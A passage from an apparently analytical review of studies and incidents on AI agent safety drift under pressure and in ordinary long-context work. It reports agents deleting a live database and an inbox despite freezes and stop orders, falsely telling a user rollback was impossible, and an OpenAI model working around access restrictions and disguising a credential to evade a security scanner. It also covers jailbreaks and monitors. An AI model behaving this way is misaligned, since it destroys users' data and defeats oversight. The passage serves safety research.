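|---|---|
| 30 steps of direct pressure | All seven |
| Takeover after GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover after a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Takeover after a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst after taking over from the pressured agent, generally increasing the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.

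A model's resistance to hostile emails did not predict its resistance to a bad history. This is probably because a model can recognize and dismiss an email's argument for another goal, whereas a bad history contains a series of steps toward that goal that look like the model's own. A company that tested Qwen3-235B only against the emails would have seen no drift, and might then have let it finish a job started by a cheaper model, whose earlier steps could have shifted its goal.

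This is weak transfer, though the second condition still included adversarial pressure. GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure before the takeover, and the pressure continued afterward. The runs with a temporary goal also seem to include some pressure, since the agent in one transcript mentions groundwater contamination and investors demanding climate action. All the pressured takeovers began from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the results could depend on quirks of that run.

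There is also a question of what the newer models inherited. They received the old portfolio along with the old text, and Menon and colleagues scored the whole portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable holdings − unsuitable holdings) ÷ total budget

This score is 0 if everything is in suitable stocks and 1 if nothing is. After the 32-step phase, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the green ones. In a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective and called two green stocks prime candidates for sale, but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. That seems more like excessive caution than a new goal. Menon and colleagues count it as drift because the system prompt instructs the model to use the entire budget, including money already invested.

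Drift was higher after 32 steps than after 16 for most models, but some of that difference could come from how drift is scored. Suppose each quarter brings the same budget, GPT-4o-mini never switches back to profit, and the new model invests correctly for ten quarters without selling anything. Unsuitable stocks would then make up 72% of the portfolio in the shorter version (26 of 36 quarters) and 81% in the longer one (42 of 52), even if the extra text had no effect on the model.

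A model's own faithful work can also mislead it. In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Standard Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning enabled, Claude usually switched to the new goal. In one of these runs it wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", although its earlier trades had been correct under the original prompt.

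Menon and colleagues also built a hospital version, in which the system prompt tells the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition, and the pressure is toward treating the sickest first. Inheritance was weaker in this version, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after taking over from the pressured agent. An agent that "drifts" in this test is doing what most doctors would consider right. Low goal drift therefore means that an agent obeys its instructions, which is safe only if those instructions are safe.

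### Persona drift in ordinary conversation

Training gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to see when they depart from this character.

The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model's normal answers. They then subtracted the mean of the role averages from the normal average to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

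Interventions supported this interpretation. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more often took on other identities, and Qwen invented birthplaces and years of work experience. Pushing activations toward the assistant end made role-play jailbreaks less successful.

The researchers then ran 100 simulated conversations in each of four areas, each lasting up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. In coding and writing help, the models moved slightly but stayed within their normal range. They drifted well outside it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models tested, regardless of which of three models played the user.

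The users in the emotional conversations weren't trying to change the model. Some users in the philosophical conversations were, for example by accusing it of "still hedging", but they didn't ask for anything harmful. Ordinary content can therefore change a model, and the effect depends heavily on the kind of content.

Accumulation seems to matter much less than the latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model in a therapy-like conversation may drift further over time simply because the user discloses more. Earlier turns could still have an indirect effect, because they shape what the user says next. Sending the same emotional message after two turns and after fourteen would help separate these explanations.

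It remains unclear how unsafe the drift is. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role for one turn, then asked it a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. A model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

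That test relied on role prompts, so it doesn't measure how often conversations with distressed users lead to harm. A case study shows that the harm can be severe. As a simulated user in distress kept talking to Llama 3.3 70B, the model drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers staged this conversation to see whether the model would go wrong, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs either.

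They also tested a remedy that stops activations from falling below a typical level on the axis. In Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. It also prevented the harmful replies in the case study. This is some evidence that the attacks and the unplanned drift share a mechanism, since the same intervention helped against both.

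The stable coding conversations are only partly reassuring, because fifteen turns of chat about code are very different from an agent session with hundreds of tool calls, and all three models are well behind current frontier models.

### Habits that an agent saves for later

Some agents change how they handle future tasks by editing their operating instructions, changing how they manage memory, or saving new tools, without any change to the model's weights. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shortcut that helps with one ordinary task becomes unsafe in another. In one case, an agent wrote a tool in which hiding sensitive details was optional instead of the default.

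The benchmark has 48 task sequences for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. An agent first works through five tasks, receives feedback on whether it completed them, and may save changes. It then faces five safety tests in separate sessions, with further changes switched off. A paired agent without the ability to edit itself takes the same tests. With three models, this makes 720 tests:

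| | Self-editing agents | Paired agents |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 47.2% | 35.7% |
| Failed on safety | 43.9% | 0% |

The paired agent had zero failures because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept only tests that the paired agent had passed, then had a program rewrite each one up to five times, looking for a version that the self-editing agent failed and the paired agent passed.

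Such a search can produce a large gap by chance alone. Suppose self-editing made no difference and each agent failed at random a quarter of the time. In about 71% of cases, a search with six tries would still find a version that only the self-editing agent failed. Das and colleagues guard against this by having a judge model check whether each failure stems from something the agent saved. The results therefore depend heavily on that judge, which ran on Kimi K2.5, one of the three models under test.

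The counts for every version the search tried are more informative because they include the unsuccessful tries. Self-editing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), while the paired agents, which had no saved habits, failed 833 (24%). Only the self-editing agent failed in 514 versions, and only the paired agent failed in 242. Self-editing did seem to increase failures, but only by about a third. Even these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures.

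Nobody in these sequences asked for harm, but the tasks rewarded speed, completeness or consistency, and the agent generalized too far. Some of the resulting failures were clearly unsafe, such as leaking private information and skipping a confirmation step. Another, stating guesses as facts, was partly a competence problem. As in Jones and colleagues' search, these benignly worded sequences were selected adversarially.

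*SEABENCH* gave every agent the same number of earlier tasks, so it doesn't address the effect of length. Its failures also don't require a long conversation, because the habit is saved in a file and reappears in a fresh session. Clearing the context would therefore not remove it.

A monitor that read Kimi's written reasoning stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well for saved tools, where the reasoning can look harmless while the defect is in the tool's code.

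### Opinions after an argument and after a book

AIhub's *The malleable mind* (March 2026) reported that Grok 4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after being "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. "Trained on" is misleading, because the article also says that the effect needs no parameter updates, and the underlying paper makes clear that the model read the text in its context.

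That paper is by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, then asked the same question again. In the deliberate conditions, it debated another model or faced ten rounds of persuasion about moral dilemmas and requests that some models refuse. In the incidental ones, it read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a topic online, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. These are the shares of answers that changed:

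| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Deliberate pressure had the larger effect, but the two conditions also used different questions, so the difference between the columns can't be attributed to intent alone. The ranking of models also changed between conditions. GPT-5 changed its answer far more often than Claude 4 Sonnet under persuasion but less often after reading. This is slight evidence, since only four models were in both conditions, but like the takeovers in the trading simulation, it suggests that a model's response to deliberate pressure is a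 poor predictor of how it responds when nobody is trying to change it.

Few of these changes are clearly unsafe. If a model's political opinion shifts after it reads a long book, that is a problem for consistency, though some users would want an assistant to take account of what it has just read. Changed answers to the requests in the debates are more relevant to safety, because a model can end up accepting a request it had refused. A model can also start refusing a request it had accepted. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused these requests and tended to persuade the other model that they were harmful, which the table also counts as a change.

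Some of the changes after reading may also be ordinary inconsistency. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers, but its net shift was only 7.2 percentage points toward conservative positions after conservative texts and 1.4 points the other way after progressive ones, so many of the changes evidently cancelled out. Asking the questions before and after unrelated reading would show how many answers change anyway.

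Geng and colleagues directly examined the effect of context length. Under persuasion, the models' stated opinions shifted in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while their choices in tasks with tools kept shifting as the conversation went on. To test reading, the researchers compared extracts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive works, chosen because they had already produced visible changes. Longer extracts from the conservative works generally led to larger shifts. With the progressive works, a shift appeared early or not at all, because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move in that direction.

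The researchers also hid the sentences most closely related to the survey questions. In a small subset of the data, Grok 4's shift after conservative texts was 90% both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific arguments. DeepSeek's shift after the same texts fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, but each condition had only 30 answers, so this is a difference of three answers.

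## Studies that compare benign and malicious conditions directly

In the trading simulation, several models that ignored hostile emails drifted after taking over another agent's work, which suggests that resistance to pressure may not transfer. Other studies test this more directly by giving the same models tasks with and without malicious intent. In these studies, good behaviour with an openly malicious user poorly predicted behaviour with a well-meaning one. However, none of them tests an agent on the same task after both a short and a long history.

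### The same models with good and bad users

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, gave seven models 356 office and programming tasks, with a real browser, command line, file system and messaging tool. In some tasks the user wants something harmful, while in others the user means well and any harm comes from the agent's carelessness. In one benign task, a user asks for a new function that calls an online service. GPT-4o wrote the secret key into the code, where anyone with access to the code can read it, even though the project had a separate file for secret keys.

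With benign users, the models behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks. This is how five of them compare under the two conditions:

| Model | Unsafe with a malicious user | Unsafe with a benign user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 30% | 85.7%, the highest of all seven |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.3% | Lower than 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | Lower than 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | Lower than 85.7% |
| o3-mini | 80.7% | Lower than 85.7% |

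Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the safest of the five models with malicious users and the least safe with benign ones. At least four of the ten pairs of models therefore change order between the two conditions, so Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, is at most 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4, the next version, was much safer than Sonnet 3.7 with benign users but less safe with malicious ones, so a developer who tracked only the malicious tasks would have recorded a decline in safety.

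Sonnet 3.7's failure rate is 56 percentage points higher in the benign condition, but this difference can't be attributed to good intentions because the tasks also differ. The benign tasks may contain traps that are harder to notice. The reversal in the models' ranking is more reliable, since every model faced the same tasks within each condition. But the benign tasks test things like secure programming habits, while the malicious ones test whether a model will refuse. A model could be good at one and bad at the other for reasons that have little to do with intent.

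The percentages are also rough. They exclude tasks in which the agent got stuck before it reached the danger (35% to 49% of cases), so each model's rate covers a somewhat different set of tasks. Two human annotators also rated 72% of 100 GPT-4o runs unsafe, while the automated judge rated 36% of the same runs unsafe.

In a third group of tasks, the user means well but a simulated colleague or customer tries to persuade the agent to do something harmful. Unsafe rates there ran from 44.9% to 69.2%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, they were more than double those with a malicious user. So even results from one kind of attack can be a poor predictor of results from another.

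### The same tasks in harmless and harmful words

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, removed the main weakness of that comparison by keeping the task fixed. They wrote 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, each with a harmless instruction and a danger that appears only during the work. In one, an email asks the reader to download and run a script that is malware. They then rewrote the instructions so that the user openly asks for the harm. The better-aligned models caused harm substantially less often under these instructions than under the harmless ones.

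The obvious explanation is that the model can recognise an openly malicious sentence. Without one, the open-weight agents caused harm in more than 90% of tasks and never explicitly refused. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48%. These figures count a task as harmful if harm occurred in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run is lower. Opus caused harm in all three runs of 89 tasks, which puts its single-run rate between 36% and 42%.

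"Benign" describes only the user here. In 159 of the 300 tasks, the threat is in the environment, such as a phishing page, a deceptive pop-up or a gambling site, and some of the other tasks contain malicious scripts. Opus did better on the 141 tasks that Ding and colleagues classify as harms the agent initiates (40.4%, against 54.7% for the environmental threats). The 40.4% figure is closer to a measure of benign accumulation.

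The study's most relevant finding for long tasks is that when the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, under both wordings. At each step after the fifth, refusals occurred in only one or two tasks, although the agents could take up to 15 steps. Ding and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly takes effect when the model first sees the task and seldom does so later. If that holds for longer runs, safety training would offer little protection when an agent meets its first real danger at step 200.

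The drop comes between the first step and the second, when the context has hardly grown, so it isn't erosion. Part of it may be a sorting effect, because the agent immediately refuses the tasks with the most visible dangers, and the tasks that continue are those where the danger is hard to see. Separating the explanations would require showing the agent the same danger at step 1 and at step 10.

Splitting a task into subtasks made harm more likely. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's harm rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when it was used in CoAct-1, a system in which one model plans and another carries out the steps. The researchers then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had always refused alone and CoAct-1 had never refused. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original instruction again, and in 79.1% when given the planner's list of subtasks. Selecting tasks this way favours a large gap, but this one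 is wide enough that selection probably doesn't account for all of it. An agent that is far into a long task also works from its own to-do lists and summaries, so it might lose track of the task's purpose in the same way.

Ding and colleagues also ran six setups on two older benchmarks. VPI-Bench tests attacks that place instructions on the screen. OS-Harm consists mostly of attacks but includes one category of mistakes on ordinary tasks. MirrorGuard, in the table, is a safety system that monitors and rewrites an agent's reasoning.

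| Setup | Harmless instructions (*Blind Spot*) | VPI-Bench | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B with a safety prompt | 94.7% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with a safety prompt | 92.0% | 19.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0% | 65.3% | 9.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with MirrorGuard | 52.3% | 14.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.0% | 44.3% | 9.3% |
| EvoCUA-8B with MirrorGuard | 16.0% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

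Here the rankings agree better than in OpenAgentSafety. The rank correlation between the first column and the others is about 0.6 and 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Six setups built on four models can't establish much, but this is the best evidence for transfer among these comparisons. It is evidence about order only. Anyone who read Sonnet's 9% on OS-Harm as an estimate of its failures under harmless instructions would have been out by a factor of eight. (The last row is also less impressive than it looks. EvoCUA with MirrorGuard refused 17 of 36 tasks on an ordinary test of competence.)

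### Hidden intent and unfinished tasks

Hidden malice falls between open malice and no malice. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built 375 harmful tasks that vary in how well the request conceals its purpose and how many tools the agent has to use in sequence. They added 60 harmless tasks as controls. For nearly every model and level of complexity, models refused less often as the concealment improved.

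When the researchers asked the models beforehand whether the tasks might be harmful, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time. But when the same models had to choose tools and carry out the tasks, their refusal rates ranged from 16% to 78%. The models could apparently identify harm when asked to look for it, but did not reliably do so while carrying out the tasks.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in third-party add-ons. It collected 263 risky "skills", packages of instructions and code that users download for their agents, and paired each with an innocent request. Across 15 agent systems, the unsafe rate averaged 22.0% for openly malicious skills and 35.6% for skills that are dangerous only in certain circumstances, such as when the user hasn't authorised an action. The agents also warned the user less often about the second kind (51.4% against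 62.9%). The two groups contain different skills, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in OpenAgentSafety.

The effect of complexity in Ma and colleagues' tests is harder to interpret. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more often when a harmful task needed a longer chain of tools. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox" and argue that the safety is only apparent, because the agent can't manage the task and its failure looks like a refusal. The controls partly support this. Qwen3-32B refused 16% of the harmful tasks and 19% of the harmless ones, so its refusals don't show whether it noticed the harm.

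One of the paper's own results counts against the argument that failed planning generally inflates refusals. In a second version of the test, the researchers told the agent which tool to use at each step, which removes most of the planning. Refusals should then have fallen, but they rose for all eight models, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro they doubled, from 39% to 78%. The list of tools may have revealed the plan. Either way, as in the padding experiments, the refusal rates are hard to interpret without completion rates on equally hard harmless tasks.

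Ma and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini were exceptions to the first-step pattern. About 75% of GPT-5's refusals and 51% of GPT-5-Mini's came after the agent had started work, compared with less than 10% for the other six models. On average, GPT-5 carried out 14% of the harmful steps in a task, while Qwen3-32B carried out 79%. So only some of these models stop checking after the first step, and developers can evidently build agents that keep checking.

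### Searching for failures and setting traps

Jones and colleagues began their search on computer-use agents with everyday tasks from OSWorld, a test of competence. In their method, a language model slightly changes the instruction, an agent carries it out, and a second model judges whether anything harmful happened. If nothing did, the program uses the record of the run to rewrite the instruction again, up to ten times. Other models check that each version still sounds plausible and harmless.

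With Claude 4.5 Haiku, this search produced harm from up to 72.5% of the starting points in tasks on core parts of the operating system, and from up to 60.8% in tasks that span several applications. These are success rates for the whole search, not for a single rewording. If each rewording had an independent 12% chance of causing harm and the program learned nothing from its failures, at least one of ten tries would still succeed 72% of the time. That 12% would apply to wordings written to cause harm, not to ordinary requests.

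The screening of tasks before the search gives a better indication of ordinary risk. The researchers ran each of the 66 original tasks five times and, for Haiku, kept only the 58 that produced no harm in any run. About one task in eight had therefore gone wrong at least once in five attempts, which means that between 2% and 12% of runs caused harm. That rate is above zero but far below 72.5%. It is a rough estimate, because the researchers chose the tasks by hand and a human check confirmed only about 80% of the harms that the automated judge reported.

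The search does give one reason to expect transfer, at least between models. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions found with Haiku or Opus, which people had confirmed were harmless in wording but harmful in effect, and gave them to seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once in three runs. For instance, vague requests to clean something up led agents to delete too much. This looks like a shared weakness in how agents interpret vague instructions, which ordinary people often give.

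Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, come closer to measuring a rate. They count an action as overeager when it goes beyond what the user authorised and either changes something or reads something sensitive. In their leading example, a user asked Claude Code to tidy a folder that held two junk files, some project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and it deleted everything.

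The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Before admitting a scenario, the researchers played it through with scripted cautious, moderate and reckless behaviour, and kept it only if the reckless script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. This test selects for scenarios that contain a trap, but it doesn't use the real agents' failures. The resulting rates therefore estimate how often an agent falls into a trap of this kind when one is present. Under the conditions for transfer set out earlier, a forecast for ordinary use also requires knowing how often real folders contain such traps. *SNARE (2026)* reports overeager behaviour in 19.5% of benign tasks, but that rate is harder to interpret because its scenarios are generated adaptively to draw out the behaviour.

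In Qu and colleagues' tests, the software around the model mattered more than the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let the agent continue by default, had overeager rates of 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands, which stops to ask, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the software. No one could have predicted that spread from the result of an attack on the bare model.

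Their most useful experiment compares pairs of prompts that are identical except for a paragraph stating what the user has authorised. Claude Code overstepped in none of the scenarios with the paragraph and in 17.1% without it. The published significance test is consistent with 13 failures in 76 pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain, but all the changes went in one direction. The experimenters deliberately removed the kind of sentence that compaction can remove accidentally, and the result resembles Chen's: agents respect limits stated in their context but often fail to infer them when they are missing. A benchmark whose prompts spell out the limits would therefore have given Claude Code a perfect score.

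### A detector that failed on real conversations

Researchers invented all the benign tasks discussed so far, and a study of jailbreak detection shows how much that can matter. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that reads the user's messages and computes how a model's weights would have to change to make the model agree to the request. Dangerous requests tend to require similar changes, so the detector scores each conversation by how closely its computed change matches that pattern.

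ROC-AUC measures the detector's accuracy as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A perfect detector has an ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The detector achieved 0.98 when distinguishing 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from 183 harmless ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about topics such as cooking and travel. It achieved 0.76 when distinguishing the same jailbreaks from 2,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots.

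The practical result was worse than the fall in score. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Real users write about distressing subjects, ask sharp technical questions and play roles, and all of this can resemble an attack. (Some of the WildChat conversations also contained actual jailbreak text, which Sheta and colleagues left in as part of real traffic.)

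Length may explain part of the gap. The synthetic conversations mostly had two turns, while the researchers had matched the real ones to the attacks in length. The detector scores a conversation by its most suspicious stretch of three messages, so a longer conversation has more chances to trigger it. But a version that reads all the user's messages together and gives a single score fell by a similar amount, from 0.98 to 0.74, so the extra chances can't explain the whole drop.

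The results on attacks were just as unstable. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the three-message detector scored 0.31, meaning it usually rated the attack as more innocent than an ordinary conversation. If a detector trained to recognize attacks can't distinguish these from normal use, adversarial and benign text are harder to tell apart by the text alone than the labels suggest. Results obtained with invented harmless material may also not carry over to real harmless material, even when no attacks are involved.

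### Context length is mostly missing

Sheta and colleagues' study is the only one in this section that varies the amount of context, and it does so for a detector, not an agent. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROC-AUC fell from 0.81 when the detector read one message at a time to 0.74 when it read them all together, apparently because harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.56 to 0.59, though both scores are close to chance.

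Ma and colleagues vary the number of tools a task needs, which lengthens the context as a side effect but also makes the task harder. Ding and colleagues record when refusals happen within short runs. The comparisons in OpenAgentSafety, *OpenSkillRisk*, the Jones search and *Overeager Coding Agents* provide no evidence about length. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that the large amount of text in web pages distracts agents from danger, since tasks with a browser had the highest unsafe rates of any tool (59% to 75%), but those tasks also involve logins, redirects and other difficulties absent from the other tasks.

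So whether erosion found under attack would also appear in ordinary work remains untested. An experiment could test this by giving an agent the same decision in openly malicious and innocent wording, each after a short history and a long one. In an invented example, unsafe actions rise from 10% to 40% with the malicious wording and from 20% to 22% with the innocent wording. The agent would then be losing its ability to refuse while remaining about as careless as before, and a claim of general collapse would be wrong. If both rates rose by 30 points, the claim would be much better supported.

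### The case for transfer and the case against

People who expect attack results to transfer to ordinary use can argue that millions of users unintentionally explore the same contexts that attackers search deliberately, so someone will eventually reach by accident any failure that an attacker finds by a plausible route. Attacks would then be an efficient way to find rare failures before customers encounter them. The instructions that Jones and colleagues found fit this argument well, because they are ordinary sentences and work on models they were not designed for. Ordinary use also exposes models to adversaries. A well-meaning user's inbox contains phishing emails, and an agent that is vulnerable to them will fall for them during routine work. On this view, the high failure rates with benign users suggest that attack studies, if anything, understate the problem.

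The opposing argument is that most attack studies measure whether a model recognises bad intent, which ordinary failures don't involve. When an agent is about to delete the only copy of a password file, the request gives it no reason to refuse, but it needs to check what it is deleting and ask first. The evidence that this is a different skill is fairly good. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed rank, harm dropped when Ding and colleagues made the same tasks openly malicious, and refusals fell as Ma and colleagues hid the purpose better. A developer could train a model to refuse every published jailbreak without making it any less likely to delete the file.

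The second argument seems stronger for attacks that openly ask for harm. It also narrows the earlier inference that a failed attack is reassuring about ordinary text that pushes more weakly in the same direction. The wording of an openly malicious request helps trigger the refusal, so resistance to it gives no assurance about a harmless sentence that leads to the same action.

The argument from scale still holds for attacks that don't depend on the model misjudging someone's intent, such as planting text that makes a summary drop a rule or exploiting a vague instruction. Ordinary users can run into the same faults that these attacks exploit. But even if they eventually do, the failures may be rare, and rare failures don't amount to collapse.

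## Cases from deployed agents

Agents have also broken limits outside controlled experiments, in real work or in runs meant to measure something else. The questions for each case are whether there was an adversary, whether the context had grown long, and whether any evidence links the failure to that growth.

| Case | Adversary | Long context | Evidence that length was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
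| Replit database deletion, July 2025 | None | Unknown, though the project was in its ninth day | None |
| ChatGPT in long conversations, August 2025 | None needed | Yes | The developer's statement, without figures |
| OpenClaw inbox deletion, February 2026 | None | Yes, according to the user | The user's own explanation |
| Unauthorised GitHub post, reported July 2026 | None | Probably | A general remark by the developer, without figures |
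| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No outsider, but the task was to hack software | Yes | Riskier actions came with more reasoning effort |

### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

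Nobody was attacking the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project, but the agent's context was not necessarily long by then. The agent may have started a new session every morning, and compaction may have shortened older sessions.

The agent may never have followed the code freeze reliably, rather than following it at first and then lapsing. Before the deletion, Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which he recalled starting work on the day of the deletion despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes".

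Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had panicked in response to empty query results. This isn't good evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its own failure is just more text generated from the same conversation. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he then recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation protects live data whether the agent forgets, misreads or ignores a freeze.

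### An inbox deleted after compaction

The OpenClaw case has a more specific link to accumulated context. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, and Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had been testing it on a small "toy" inbox for weeks. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she tried it on her real inbox in February 2026. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it deleted hundreds of emails.

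Willison (2026) reproduces the user's posts and describes her screenshots. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She had to run to the host computer to shut the agent down.

According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction. This is quite plausible, because Wang and colleagues gave an inbox agent almost the same instruction, and it deleted emails without approval only after compaction.

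Still, this is one user's diagnosis, and she was not certain of it. When someone suggested that the agent was following leftover instructions to "be proactive", Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) adds that the agent may have reverted to how it behaved on the toy inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the events "reportedly" happened and cites a single news article. All these accounts rely on Yue's posts, so they don't independently confirm the cause.

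A dropped instruction also explains only how the deletions began. Yue sent her orders to stop later, so compaction of the inbox can't easily explain why the agent didn't obey them. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished its current run, or the agent may have received them and carried on. The second possibility would be far more worrying, but the screenshots don't show which happened.

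The summary that OpenClaw wrote during compaction would be the best evidence. If Yue's instruction was missing from it, someone could add the instruction back, run the agent again, and see whether it still deleted anything. The weeks of success on the toy inbox are a weaker comparison, because the two inboxes differed in content as well as size.

### An agent that posted its results in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use within the company, it broke rules in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

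One failure occurred in an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit to a public GitHub repository. The model found a significant improvement, spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, and submitted its work publicly.

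OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Two legitimate sets of instructions conflicted, and no attacker was involved. The model may have lost track of the Slack rule, but that would not explain why it spent an hour getting past a barrier that was still in place. Earlier models gave up at the same barrier. Persistence is therefore a better explanation than forgetting, and it can increase the number of failures simply by giving the model more opportunities to fail.

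Forgetting explains another of OpenAI's examples even less well. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it. The model then disguised a credential to get past the scanner and described this as circumvention, both to the user and in its reasoning.

The same post does contain the most direct statement from a developer that length affects agents' safety. OpenAI found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run). After OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, it stayed aligned for longer. This is stronger evidence than an association between long runs and failures, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and saw an improvement. It also suggests the problem was lost instructions rather than weakened values, as in the compaction experiments. But OpenAI gives no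 failure rates or run lengths, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Long conversations with people in distress

A year earlier, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The post warns that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that violates its safeguards.

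OpenAI's statement is some of the best evidence for erosion in ordinary use. A user in distress isn't trying to defeat the model, OpenAI can observe a vast number of real conversations, and the admission is unflattering to the company. However, the statement gives no figures and concerns a chatbot with no tools or approval rules.

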